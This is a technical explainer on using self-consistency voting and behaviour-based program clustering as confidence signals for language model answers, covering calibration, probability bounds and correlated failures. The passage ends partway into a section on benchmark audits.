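# Self-consistency voting and behaviour-based clustering as confidence signals for language model answers

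## How repeated sampling becomes a confidence score

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Self-consistency voting and behaviour-based clustering use this variation to estimate how far to trust a model's output. In both methods, the user asks the question many times, groups the answers that count as the same, and takes the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence score. If 18 of 20 answers fall into that group, the score is 0.9. Self-consistency voting groups responses by their final answer, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Behaviour-based clustering is for questions whose answers are programs. It runs all the programs on the same inputs and groups those that return the same outputs.

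Neither method checks answers against a reference oracle (a trusted source of correct outputs). This makes the scores attractive, because nobody has such an oracle in ordinary use. But it also means the scores measure how often a model repeats itself, and experiments are needed to show whether repeated answers are more likely to be correct.

### Why one prompt gives many answers

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder picks one token and appends it to the text. Then the cycle starts again with the longer text. The probability of token i is

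pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens, whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
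| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token, while a sampling decoder draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. At temperature 1, the sampling decoder picks something other than "look up the order" about 36% of the time. Each token becomes part of the context for the next one, so a small early difference can change the rest of the answer.

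If this single token were the whole answer, the share of samples that agree would settle near 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and near 0.45 at temperature 2 over many samples, even with the same model and question. An agreement score therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings, and a cut-off tuned at one temperature may not suit another.

Answers often differ even at temperature zero, where the software normally switches to greedy decoding. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines requested 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The texts differed because computers round when they add decimal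 numbers, so the order of addition affects the last digits. On a shared server, that order depends on how many requests the machine processes together. When the researchers switched to routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites reports of the same effect in generated code and in the final answers that software extracts from a model's text.

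This leftover variation makes results harder to reproduce, and it is a poor basis for a confidence score because it depends on server load. Both methods deliberately sample at a temperature above zero.

### Voting on final answers

The vote began as a way to get more questions right. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, started from chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Until then researchers had usually taken the one greedy answer. The new procedure had three steps:

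1. Prompt the model with worked examples, so that it reasons first and answers last.
2. Sample many outputs in place of the single greedy one.
3. Extract the final answer from each output, ignore the reasoning that led to it, and return the answer that occurs most often.

One of the paper's examples is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding from Google's PaLM-540B model gave 60 − 20 = 40. Of the sampled outputs, one computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Both the vote and the case for reading agreement as confidence depend on the hypothesis that correct reasoning can reach one answer by several routes, while mistakes scatter over many answers.

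Let a₁ to aₘ be the final answers of m samples. The vote returns the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is one if sample i gave the answer a and zero otherwise. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) includes the extraction step in the same formula, which is sensible because the count depends on it. The agreement share is the winning count divided by m. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) defines it the same way.

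The method spread because of an early result on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability the model had assigned to the output, but this gave 74.1%, which was no improvement. The outputs' probabilities were very close together, and the researchers concluded that they did little to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

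"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" treated confidence as a side observation. On GSM8K, the paper compared accuracy with the percentage of samples that matched the voted answer, found the two highly correlated, and suggested that low agreement could serve as an "uncertainty estimate". Ding stresses that voting was originally meant to raise accuracy, and that later users adopted the agreement share as a confidence score.

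### Why text matching fails for programs

Counting matching answers requires an equivalence test, a rule for deciding whether two answers are the same. This is trivial for multiple-choice questions, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes, because the answer is one letter. Numbers take a little more care. Wang and colleagues' parser took the first number after "The answer is", so that "$18" and "18" would count as the same answer. Free prose is harder to compare. Semantic entropy, a related score, groups prose answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

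Comparing programs by their text can separate equivalent programs and group together programs that behave differently. Two programs can use different variable names, loops and library calls and still return the same outputs. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, give an example in which a model produces two differently written but equivalent programs with probability 0.3 each. A score that treats them as separate answers cannot exceed 0.3, although the solution they share has probability 0.6. Conversely, changing < to <= adds one character and barely affects textual similarity, but it can make a correct program wrong.

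What matters about a program is what it returns. Ideally two programs would count as the same only if they gave equal outputs on every possible input, but no general procedure can decide that. Ravuri and Amarasinghe settle for a finite set of test inputs, and proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model n times for a program that solves the task.
2. Ask the model m times for a test input. It supplies the input only, with no expected output.
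3. Run every program on every input in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep faulty code from doing damage, and record each program's outputs in order as a list.
4. Put two programs in the same cluster only if their whole lists match exactly.
5. Divide the size of the largest cluster by n. If this largest-cluster share reaches a chosen threshold, return any program from that cluster. Otherwise return no program.

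Asking only for inputs is a sound choice because a model that misjudges the task could easily get the expected outputs wrong too. An input involves no claim about the right result, but a poorly chosen set of inputs can still miss a difference between two programs.

Voting and clustering both divide n samples into classes and report the size of the largest class divided by n. Voting groups samples that have the same final answer, while clustering groups programs that produce the same outputs on many inputs. If a task has a single input and the program only prints one number, clustering is equivalent to voting on that number.

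### Ten programs for a median

Suppose a model has written ten programs that should each return the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values when the list has even length. Six of the programs are correct. Three sort the list but return the lower of the two middle values when the length is even. One doesn't sort the list but is otherwise correct.

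| Programs | Output on [3, 1, 2] | Output on [4, 1, 3, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| 6 correct | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 that take the lower middle value | 2 | 2 |
| 1 that does not sort | 1 | 2 |

When [3, 1, 2] is the only test, nine of the ten programs agree, so the largest-cluster share is 0.9. Three of those nine are faulty, but their fault doesn't show on lists of odd length. Adding [4, 1, 3, 2] as a second test splits the programs into clusters of 6, 3 and 1, and the share drops to 0.6.

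The program that forgets to sort returns 2 on the longer list, because its two unsorted middle values are 1 and 3. On that input alone it would join the three lower-middle programs, and the clusters would be 6 and 4. Comparing whole lists of outputs separates the two faults, since (2, 2) differs from (1, 2). The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of inputs. On [1, 2, 3], which is already in order, all ten programs return 2 and the share is 1.0. Adding inputs can split a cluster but never merge two, so it either lowers the share or leaves it unchanged. Comparing the programs' text instead would probably find ten different programs and give a share of 0.1.

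If instead six programs take the lower middle value and three are correct, nine of ten still agree on [3, 1, 2]. With both inputs, the clusters are again 6, 3 and 1, and the largest still has a share of 0.6, exactly as when the largest cluster was right. But the method now returns a program that is wrong for half of all list lengths. This is a repeated error, meaning that most of one model's samples give the same wrong answer. More test inputs would not help, because the six faulty programs agree on every list. Detecting the error would take somebody who knows the correct output, such as 2.5 for the median of [4, 1, 3, 2].

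### Choosing an answer and trusting it

Picking the largest group's answer is a separate decision from trusting it, and a method can be good for the first but useless for the second. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each, and six samples agree on every question. On 80 questions, those six are right. On the other 20, the six are wrong and only two of the remaining four are right. A single random sample would be right on 52 questions on average (80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.2), while the vote is right on 80. But the agreement share is 0.6 on all 100 questions, so it can't be used to find the 20 that the vote gets wrong.

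PaLM's 74.4% accuracy on GSM8K is evidence of how well voting chooses answers. About a quarter of the voted answers are still wrong, and the accuracy figure doesn't identify them. Wang and colleagues advise that 5 or 10 samples are enough for most of the gain in accuracy, but five samples give only a coarse confidence score, because the share that agree with the voted answer can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

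### How to measure a confidence score

A smaller set of ten questions, with ten samples each, is enough to show the usual measures. Nine of the ten samples agree on each of five questions, so the score is 0.9, and four of those five voted answers are right. The score is 0.6 on each of the other five questions, and two of those voted answers are right.

*Calibration* is how closely the scores match the observed frequency of correct answers. Answers with a score of 0.9 should be right 90% of the time, but here they are right 80% of the time. Answers with a score of 0.6 are right 40% of the time. *Expected calibration error* summarises these gaps in one number, which is zero when calibration is perfect. It is calculated by grouping the questions into bins by score, then averaging the absolute difference between each bin's mean score and its fraction of correct answers, weighted by the bin's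 share of the questions. Here each bin holds half the questions, so the error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

*Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Six answers are right and four are wrong, giving 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 2. Counting each tie as half gives 17/24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. This figure is called the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. For much the same purpose, Ding uses the Spearman rank correlation between the agreement share and the correctness of the majority answer, where zero means no relation.

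A score can be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, and it can discriminate without being well calibrated. If all ten questions had a score of 0.6 and six of the ten answers were right, the calibration error would be zero, but the score would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the six right answers scored 0.9 and the four wrong ones 0.8, the ranking would be perfect, but the calibration error, with each score in its own bin, would be 0.38. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Someone with a set of questions whose answers are known can find that answers scored 0.9 are right 80% of the time and relabel that score as 0.8, but relabelling cannot separate right and wrong answers that have the same score.

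The remaining measures apply when a system uses the score to decide whether to answer. *Abstention* means returning no answer, or passing the case to a person, when the score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a system answers five of the ten questions above and abstains on the other five. *Coverage*, the fraction of questions it answers, is then 0.5. *Selective risk*, the error rate among the questions it answers, is one in five, or 0.2. Without a threshold, coverage would be 1 and the risk 0.4. The threshold lowers the risk, but it also withholds two correct answers. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, which is the most practical of these measures for choosing a threshold.

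An agreement share is not a probability, and Ding does not treat it as one, partly because its lowest possible value depends on the kind of question. With four options, the most frequent answer must have at least a quarter of the votes, even if the model picks at random. The share can fall far lower on AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A share of 0.4 is therefore close to the minimum on a four-option question but would be unlikely to occur by chance on AIME.

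### What each method requires

Voting needs a final answer that software can extract and compare, which a letter of advice or a business plan does not have. Wang and colleagues restrict voting to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, but say that it could extend to open text given a good measure of whether two answers agree. Voting also needs a rule for outputs in which the parser finds no answer; Ding counts them as wrong.

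Behaviour-based clustering works only if the generated programs can be run safely many times. For 100 programs and 20 test inputs, Ravuri and Amarasinghe's procedure takes 120 model calls and 2,000 sandbox runs. They warn that sophisticated attacks might still escape a sandbox or exhaust its resources. A script that sends payments or deletes records is harder to isolate than a function that computes a median, because someone must first build a harmless imitation of the system it acts on.

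Their procedure also assumes that every input has exactly one correct output. If a task accepts the elements of a set in any order, two correct programs may print them in different orders and end up in separate clusters, so the share will understate how many programs are correct. Ravuri and Amarasinghe exclude such tasks, though they think a similar method could handle them with a different equivalence test. Differences in formatting can also separate correct programs. In the median example, one correct program might print 2 and another 2.0 for the list [3, 1, 2], and a sandbox that compares printed text would put them in different clusters.

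Both methods use only a model's outputs, so they work with models available only through a company's paid interface.

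## What probability theory says agreement can and cannot show

For a fixed model, prompt and temperature, each possible final answer has some probability of appearing in a single sample. Users usually can't see these probabilities, but they can estimate them by sampling repeatedly. By the law of large numbers, if the samples are independent, the share that give a particular answer approaches that answer's probability as the number of samples grows. The agreement share therefore approaches the probability of the model's most likely answer, and the vote returns that answer, whether or not it is correct.

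### The vote converges on the most likely answer

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) turns the law into a short proof about votes. Compare the right answer with any one wrong answer. If the right answer is more probable, its chance of collecting more votes tends to 1 as the samples increase. If it is less probable, that chance tends to 0. Two invented questions show the difference:

| | First question | Second question |
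|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probabilities of wrong answers | 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 | 0.45, with 0.15 scattered over many others |
| Chance that one sample is right | 30% | 40% |
| Chance that a vote over 1,000 samples is right | about 97% | about 4% |
| Agreement share with very many samples | 0.30 | 0.45 |

(The figures for 1,000 samples are normal approximations.) A single sample is more likely to be right on the second question than on the first, yet the vote nearly always gets the second question wrong. On the first question the model errs 70% of the time, but its errors are split among three answers that each have a probability below 0.30, so the correct answer is still the most likely. The agreement share doesn't help here because it is higher on the question the vote gets wrong, so a threshold of 0.4 would withhold the right answer to the first question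 and return the wrong answer to the second.

The speed of convergence depends on the margin γ, the gap in probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. According to a bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), a vote over K samples returns the most likely of A possible answers with probability at least

1 − (A − 1)·exp(−Kγ²/2)

If a question has two possible answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the margin is 0.8 and ten samples are enough for a 95% guarantee. The first question above has a margin of 0.05, so the same guarantee takes about 3,300 samples. The bound overestimates the number needed, which is actually about 1,000, but both figures are far above the 5 to 40 samples that Wang and colleagues used.

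*Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows that if the right answer has probability p and some wrong answer has a higher probability q, the right answer wins a vote over N samples with probability below exp(−N(√q − √p)²). With p = 0.40 and q = 0.45, this bound is 0.23 at 1,000 samples and 0.012 at 3,000. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) covers both directions using a margin, defined as the right answer's probability minus that of the most likely wrong answer. The vote's error rate falls exponentially with more samples when the margin is positive, but more samples make the wrong result more stable when it is negative.

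Weighting the votes doesn't necessarily fix this. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) analyses votes weighted by a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. It constructs a case with several distinct wrong answers, each more probable than the best one, and shows that with enough samples the weighted vote still falls short by a constant amount, even if the reward model's scores are accurate.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

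The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting majorities in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two options and that each independently picks the right one with probability p. As the number of voters grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 1 if p is above one half and falls toward 0 if p is below it. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three voters and about 98% of the time with 101. With p = 0.4, the figures are 35.2% and about 2%.

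To see why, add two voters to a group. They can change the result only if one side led by a single vote and both newcomers side with the other. Such changes correct a wrong majority p/(1 − p) times as often as they overturn a right one, and this ratio exceeds 1 exactly when p exceeds one half. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, prove both halves of the theorem for programs that vote on an output, though without using Condorcet's name.

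When the right answer has probability p > ½, *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives exp(−2K(p − ½)²) as an upper bound on the chance that a self-consistency vote over K samples goes wrong. For 100 samples, this bound is 0.14 at p = 0.6 and 0.0003 at p = 0.7. The paper also notes that p depends on the equivalence test. In the second question above, suppose 0.10 of the scattered 0.15 is the right answer in another format, such as "1/2" instead of "0.5". After a parser merges the two forms, the right answer has 0.50 against 0.45, and the vote now converges on it.

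Condorcet's theorem differs from self-consistency voting in two ways. First, self-consistency voting allows more than two possible answers, so the right one can win with much less than half the probability, as it does at 0.30 in the first question. Second, p must be the chance of a right answer on the question at hand, not the model's average accuracy over many questions. A model that is always right on 60 questions out of 100 and always wrong on the other 40 has an average accuracy of 0.6. Voting still scores 60% however many samples are taken, whereas Condorcet's formula with p = 0.6 gives about 98% for 101 samples.

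*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) defines a question's "deceptiveness" as the chance that a sample is wrong, excluding samples with no usable answer. In the paper's model, which treats all wrong answers as a single option, ties become negligible as the number of samples grows, and deceptiveness alone determines whether the vote is right. Samples with no usable answer only increase the number of samples needed.

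### A hundred questions and one threshold

A user doesn't know which questions are deceptive, so this example mixes 100 questions of three kinds. On 70 of them, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.9. On 20, its answers scatter and none is common. On the remaining 10, the deceptive ones, it gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.9. The system abstains when the agreement share is below 0.8.

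With ten samples per question, a question of the first or third kind reaches the threshold with probability 0.93, so the system returns about 65 right answers and 9 wrong ones. With 100 samples, nearly all of these questions reach it, and the system returns 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The scattered questions practically never reach it. The extra samples make the system answer a few more questions, but the selective risk is 12.5% in both cases, or 10 wrong answers in 80.

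Changing the threshold doesn't help either. At 0.95, given enough samples, the system would answer none of the 100 questions. At any threshold between about 0.2 and 0.9, it would answer the same 80, since the 70 right answers and the 10 wrong ones all score about 0.9.

The score looks well calibrated here only because of this particular mix of questions, in which answers scored 0.9 are right 87.5% of the time. With 40 questions of the first kind and 40 of the third, the scores would be the same and half of the returned answers would be wrong. Probability theory can't determine how common deceptive questions are, so a user who wants to read 0.9 as "usually right" needs tests on questions like the ones the system will face.

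*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* warns that average accuracy can also hide the problem. Suppose the right answer has the remaining probability of 0.1 on each of the ten deceptive questions. On average, a single sample is right on 63 of the first 70 questions and one of the ten. A large vote is right on all 70 and none of the ten. Someone who looked only at the total would see an improvement from 64 to 70 and conclude that more sampling was safer on every question.

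On such questions the right answer is often present in the sample. If each sample has a 0.1 probability of being right, the right answer appears at least once in 20 samples 88% of the time, but it typically loses the vote by about 18 to 2. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the difference between producing the right answer and selecting it the "identifiability gap". As samples accumulate, the chance that at least one is right keeps rising for any question the model can sometimes solve, while the vote's accuracy levels off at the fraction of questions whose most common answer is right. The vote's accuracy can also decline with more samples, because on a deceptive question a small sample occasionally picks the right answer by luck, and a larger one does so less often.

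*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models on 150 questions, with 16 responses to each. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 responses was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the responses 43% of the time (95% confidence interval: 32% to 56%). In the other 57% or so, no method of choosing among the existing responses could have found the right answer. Even when it was present, a method would have needed information beyond the vote counts to select it.

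### How many programs the score needs

Ravuri and Amarasinghe's behaviour-based clustering comes with "exponential guarantees" about whether a cluster is really as large as it looks in the sample. The guarantees are mathematically sound within that scope, although the phrase suggests more than voting can offer.

Let C be the probability that a newly generated program belongs to a particular behaviour class. If the model generates n programs independently, the number in that class has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Suppose C is below the threshold τ, so the class ought not to pass. Its chance of passing anyway is the sum of the binomial probabilities from nτ (rounded up) to n:

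Pr(share ≥ τ) = Σₖ (n choose k) Cᵏ(1 − C)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With ten programs, a threshold of 0.8 and a class of probability 0.5, this is 56/1,024, or 5.5%. With 100 programs it is below one in a billion. Because the sum is awkward to use, Ravuri and Amarasinghe replace it with a simpler upper bound, which they derive in three steps:

1. Let S be the number of programs in the class, and pick any λ above zero. S is at least nτ exactly when exp(λS) is at least exp(λnτ). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. So the chance of passing is at most the mean of exp(λS) divided by exp(λnτ).
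2. Since the programs are independent, the mean of exp(λS) is (1 − C + C·exp(λ))ⁿ.
3. The bound holds for every λ, so choose the one that makes it smallest, which is where exp(λ) = τ(1 − C)/(C(1 − τ)).

The result is

Pr(share ≥ τ) ≤ exp(−n·KL(τ‖C)), where KL(τ‖C) = τ ln(τ/C) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − C))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell a coin of bias τ from a coin of bias C. It is zero when τ equals C and grows as they move apart. Doubling the number of programs squares the bound, so a bound of one in a thousand becomes one in a million.

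For their own experiments, Ravuri and Amarasinghe take n = 100 and a gap of 0.2 between τ and C. They put the divergence at about 0.14 and the chance of a false acceptance at about 10⁻⁶. But the divergence depends on where the gap lies as well as on its size:

| C | τ | KL(τ‖C) | Bound for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.139 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.081 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.082 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
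| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.144 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

Their figure of 10⁻⁶ is right only for probabilities near 0 or 1. For a class of probability 0.5 and a threshold of 0.7, the bound is roughly 300 times larger, or about one in 3,000. The exact binomial probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, still some forty times their figure, so looseness in the bound explains only part of the gap. Bringing the bound down to 10⁻⁶ at these values takes about 170 programs. The correction hardly matters in practice, since a risk of one in 3,000 is still small compared with the other ways the method can fail.

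One of those is the choice of class. The binomial formula applies to a class fixed before sampling, but the algorithm picks the largest class after sampling. If ten behaviours are equally likely and ten programs are generated, a behaviour fixed in advance gets three or more of them with probability 0.07. The largest cluster has three or more with probability 0.60, even though every behaviour has a true probability of 0.1. The largest cluster's share therefore tends to overestimate the true probability of its class, most of all when samples are few and answers are scattered. The problem is minor at high thresholds. At most two classes can have a probability of 0.5 each, so if no class exceeds 0.5, picking the largest at most doubles the bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in the table.

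The more serious limit is that the formula doesn't account for correctness. A false acceptance here means only that a low-probability class looked like a high-probability one in the sample. If a wrong program's class has probability 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, accepting it doesn't count as a false acceptance. The class's chance of falling below the threshold is at most exp(−0.044n), or about 1% with 100 programs.

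To infer that a program is right because its class is large, Ravuri and Amarasinghe must also assume that errors are "essentially random", the same assumption that underlies voting. This is plausible for slips such as a misplaced index, because there are many different ways to slip. It is much less plausible when the task description is easy to misread, because programs that correctly implement the same misreading can return identical outputs. In their HumanEval tests, the few wrong programs with high scores came from misunderstood prompts.

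### How many test inputs the score needs

The other guarantee covers the equivalence test. Suppose two programs give different outputs on a fraction δ of inputs. They agree on a randomly drawn input with probability 1 − δ, so a test on m independently drawn inputs misses the difference with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ.

| Fraction of inputs on which the programs differ | Missed by 20 tests | Missed by 300 tests |
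|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000001 | practically 0 |
| 10% | 0.12 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The median programs that took the lower middle value give different outputs from correct ones on most lists of even length. If half of the random test lists expose this error, 20 tests will almost certainly reveal it. Ravuri and Amarasinghe argue that most real defects similarly affect a sizeable share of inputs. Random tests are more likely to miss a program that fails only on an empty list, since random lists are rarely empty.

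They also write that the guarantees for programs and for tests "compound multiplicatively". Adding the two risks would be safer, because either failure alone can make the score wrong. Suppose a model writes each of two programs with probability 0.4, and the programs differ on 1% of inputs. Twenty random tests put them in one cluster with probability 0.82. When that happens, the largest-cluster share is about 0.8, twice what it should be. Generating a thousand more programs would only make the estimate of this inflated share more precise.

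The formula also assumes that test inputs are drawn independently at random. Ravuri and Amarasinghe instead ask GPT-4o for a "comprehensive list" of valid inputs that includes edge cases. This may work better than random sampling, because the model can include the empty list right away. But it may work much worse if the model never proposes lists of even length, because the relevant δ is then zero and no number of tests will expose the lower-middle fault. The same model may also have written the programs, so it could well miss the same case in both the programs and the tests.

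Even truly random inputs would give a guarantee only for the distribution they are drawn from. If empty lists make up 0.1% of the test distribution but 5% of what users send, 300 tests would miss a fault on empty lists with probability 0.74, and the program would then fail on one user request in twenty.

### Why independent samples fail together

All of these calculations treat the samples as independent, which is a fair assumption for a single question. The model generates each sample from the same prompt without seeing its earlier answers. Bay and Yearick examined published logs of repeated sampling and found that the remaining dependence between attempts at the same problem was close to zero.

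Across questions, however, errors are strongly correlated. If the right answer has probability 0.2 on each of the 20 scattered questions in the earlier set of 100, a single sample is wrong with probability 0.32, averaged over the whole set. If errors were independent across questions, two samples on a randomly chosen question would both be wrong with probability 0.32², or about 0.10. The actual probability is 0.216. A wrong first sample is evidence that the question is hard for the model, which raises the chance that the second is wrong too, although neither sample influenced the other.

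Eckhardt and Lee had worked out the mathematics of this for N-version programming, in which several teams of human programmers each write a program to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote on each output. Engineers hoped that failures would be independent, so that two programs that each failed once in a thousand runs would fail together once in a million. Eckhardt and Lee published their analysis first as the NASA memorandum and then as a journal article, *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*.

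In their model, θ(x) is the proportion of all the programs that might have been written which fail on input x. Choose two programs independently. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall rate, average over the inputs that users supply. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

Pr(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average of θ, the failure rate of a typical single program. The first term is what independence predicts. The variance can't be negative, so two programs chosen in this way never fail together less often than p², and they match it only if θ is the same on practically every input.

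If p = 0.01 and each input causes 1% of programs to fail, θ is constant and two programs fail together with probability 0.0001. If instead half of all programs fail on each of 2% of inputs and none fail on the rest, p is still 0.01 but the joint probability is 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005, which is fifty times higher. Here, once one program has failed, the other fails with probability 0.5. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a similar example with four possible programs and five inputs, where the joint failure rate is 0.0037, compared with 0.000034 under independence.

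The derivation needs only that some inputs are harder than others, so the result holds even if programmers don't copy each other, share a teacher or misread the same sentence. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, attribute it to ambiguous specifications, which are one possible cause. Measurements of shared failure have to allow for differences in difficulty. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, use a baseline for independent failures that treats all tests as equally hard, so they analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately to reduce the distortion.

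For behaviour-based clustering, p² + Var(θ) is an upper limit on how often two programs return the same wrong output, because it also counts cases where both fail with different outputs and would fall in separate clusters. When the output is a yes or a no, there is only one way to be wrong, so the limit is exact.

Bay and Yearick use the same variance to work out how much repeated samples tell about a model's average accuracy. They divide it by s(1 − s), where s is the average chance of a right answer, to get a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. Then n samples on one question are worth

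n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, a number that can never exceed 1/ρ. In the 100-question example, ρ is about 0.52, so the limit is about 1.9. For estimating how accurate the model is on questions of this kind, 100 answers to one question are worth less than single answers to two different questions. Someone who wants to check a confidence score should therefore spend the budget on more questions. Bay and Yearick keep this limit apart from the one on voting, which depends on how often the most common answer is right.

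### What more voters add when difficulty varies

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much majority voting would gain from more programs. They had no measurements of θ, so they tried several invented distributions. In the one they thought most realistic, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, each of the rest makes between 1% and 10% of programs fail, and a single program's failure rate is 0.0002. A vote among five programs lowers this rate about a hundredfold, but would lower it more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs failed independently. Reducing the rate to below one in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with 5 if failures were independent.

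On every input in that example, most programs are right, so additional voters always help. On inputs where more than half of all programs fail, adding voters makes the majority more likely to fail, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for p below one half. As the number of voters grows, the system's failure rate approaches the fraction of inputs on which θ exceeds one half, plus half of any fraction on which it equals one half. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the best number of programs was seven, and larger votes did worse. In another, 60% of programs failed on one group of inputs and none failed on the rest, so any vote was worse than a single program.

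### Drawing programs from different sources

One way to reduce the variance term is to stop drawing all the programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that come from different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own failure function, θ_A or θ_B. For one program from each method,

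Pr(both fail) = p_A·p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. Suppose each method has θ = 0.5 on 2% of inputs and zero elsewhere. If these are the same inputs, the joint failure rate is 0.005, as before. If half of them coincide, the rate is 0.0025, and if none do, it is zero.

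The extended model also applies to language models, with two different language models in place of the two methods. Samples from the second may reveal an error that the first repeats nearly every time. How much this helps depends on whether the two tend to fail on different questions, and models with different names or manufacturers may still fail on the same ones. Littlewood and colleagues say negative covariance may be no more than "an interesting mathematical curiosity", because nobody could justify assuming it for a real system.

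Mixing sources can also make a majority vote worse, as Littlewood and colleagues note for votes among three programs. In an invented example, three rare kinds of input each make up 1% of the total. Programs from method A always fail on the first and second kinds, those from B on the second and third, and those from C on the first and third, so each method fails on 2% of inputs. If one program from each method votes, two of the three fail on every rare input, so the system fails on 3% of inputs, compared with 2% for three programs from A alone.

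Mixing sources can also fail to help because the second source may be worse. If A fails half the time on 2% of inputs, two A programs fail together on 0.5% of inputs. A program from a poor method B might fail mainly on other inputs but still fail 60% of the time on that 2%, and then an A program and a B program fail together on 0.6%. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers can't infer the dependence between programs from how the programs were made and have to measure it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already measured it for programs written by people, in an experiment that firmly rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

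## Benchmark tests of voting as a confidence signal on short answers

In tests on questions with known answers, the error rate of high-agreement answers varies widely. When gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer to a hard science question in at least 80% of its samples, that answer was wrong almost half the time. For a group of smaller models trained to reason at length before answering, the agreement share on mathematics problems was within about four percentage points of accuracy on average.

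### Confident errors on hard questions

Ding audited 265,000 answers from gpt-4.1 and two smaller versions, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1-nano. Fifty-three "runners", members of a graduate computer science course, wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The 394 questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

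Each runner compared two conditions on the same questions: nano against mini, mini with and without chain-of-thought prompting, or mini against gpt-4.1. An average of 2.5 runners covered each question in each condition, so it was possible to check whether an error recurred under another runner's prompt. All three comparisons included mini without chain-of-thought prompting, so the table gives ranges for that condition.

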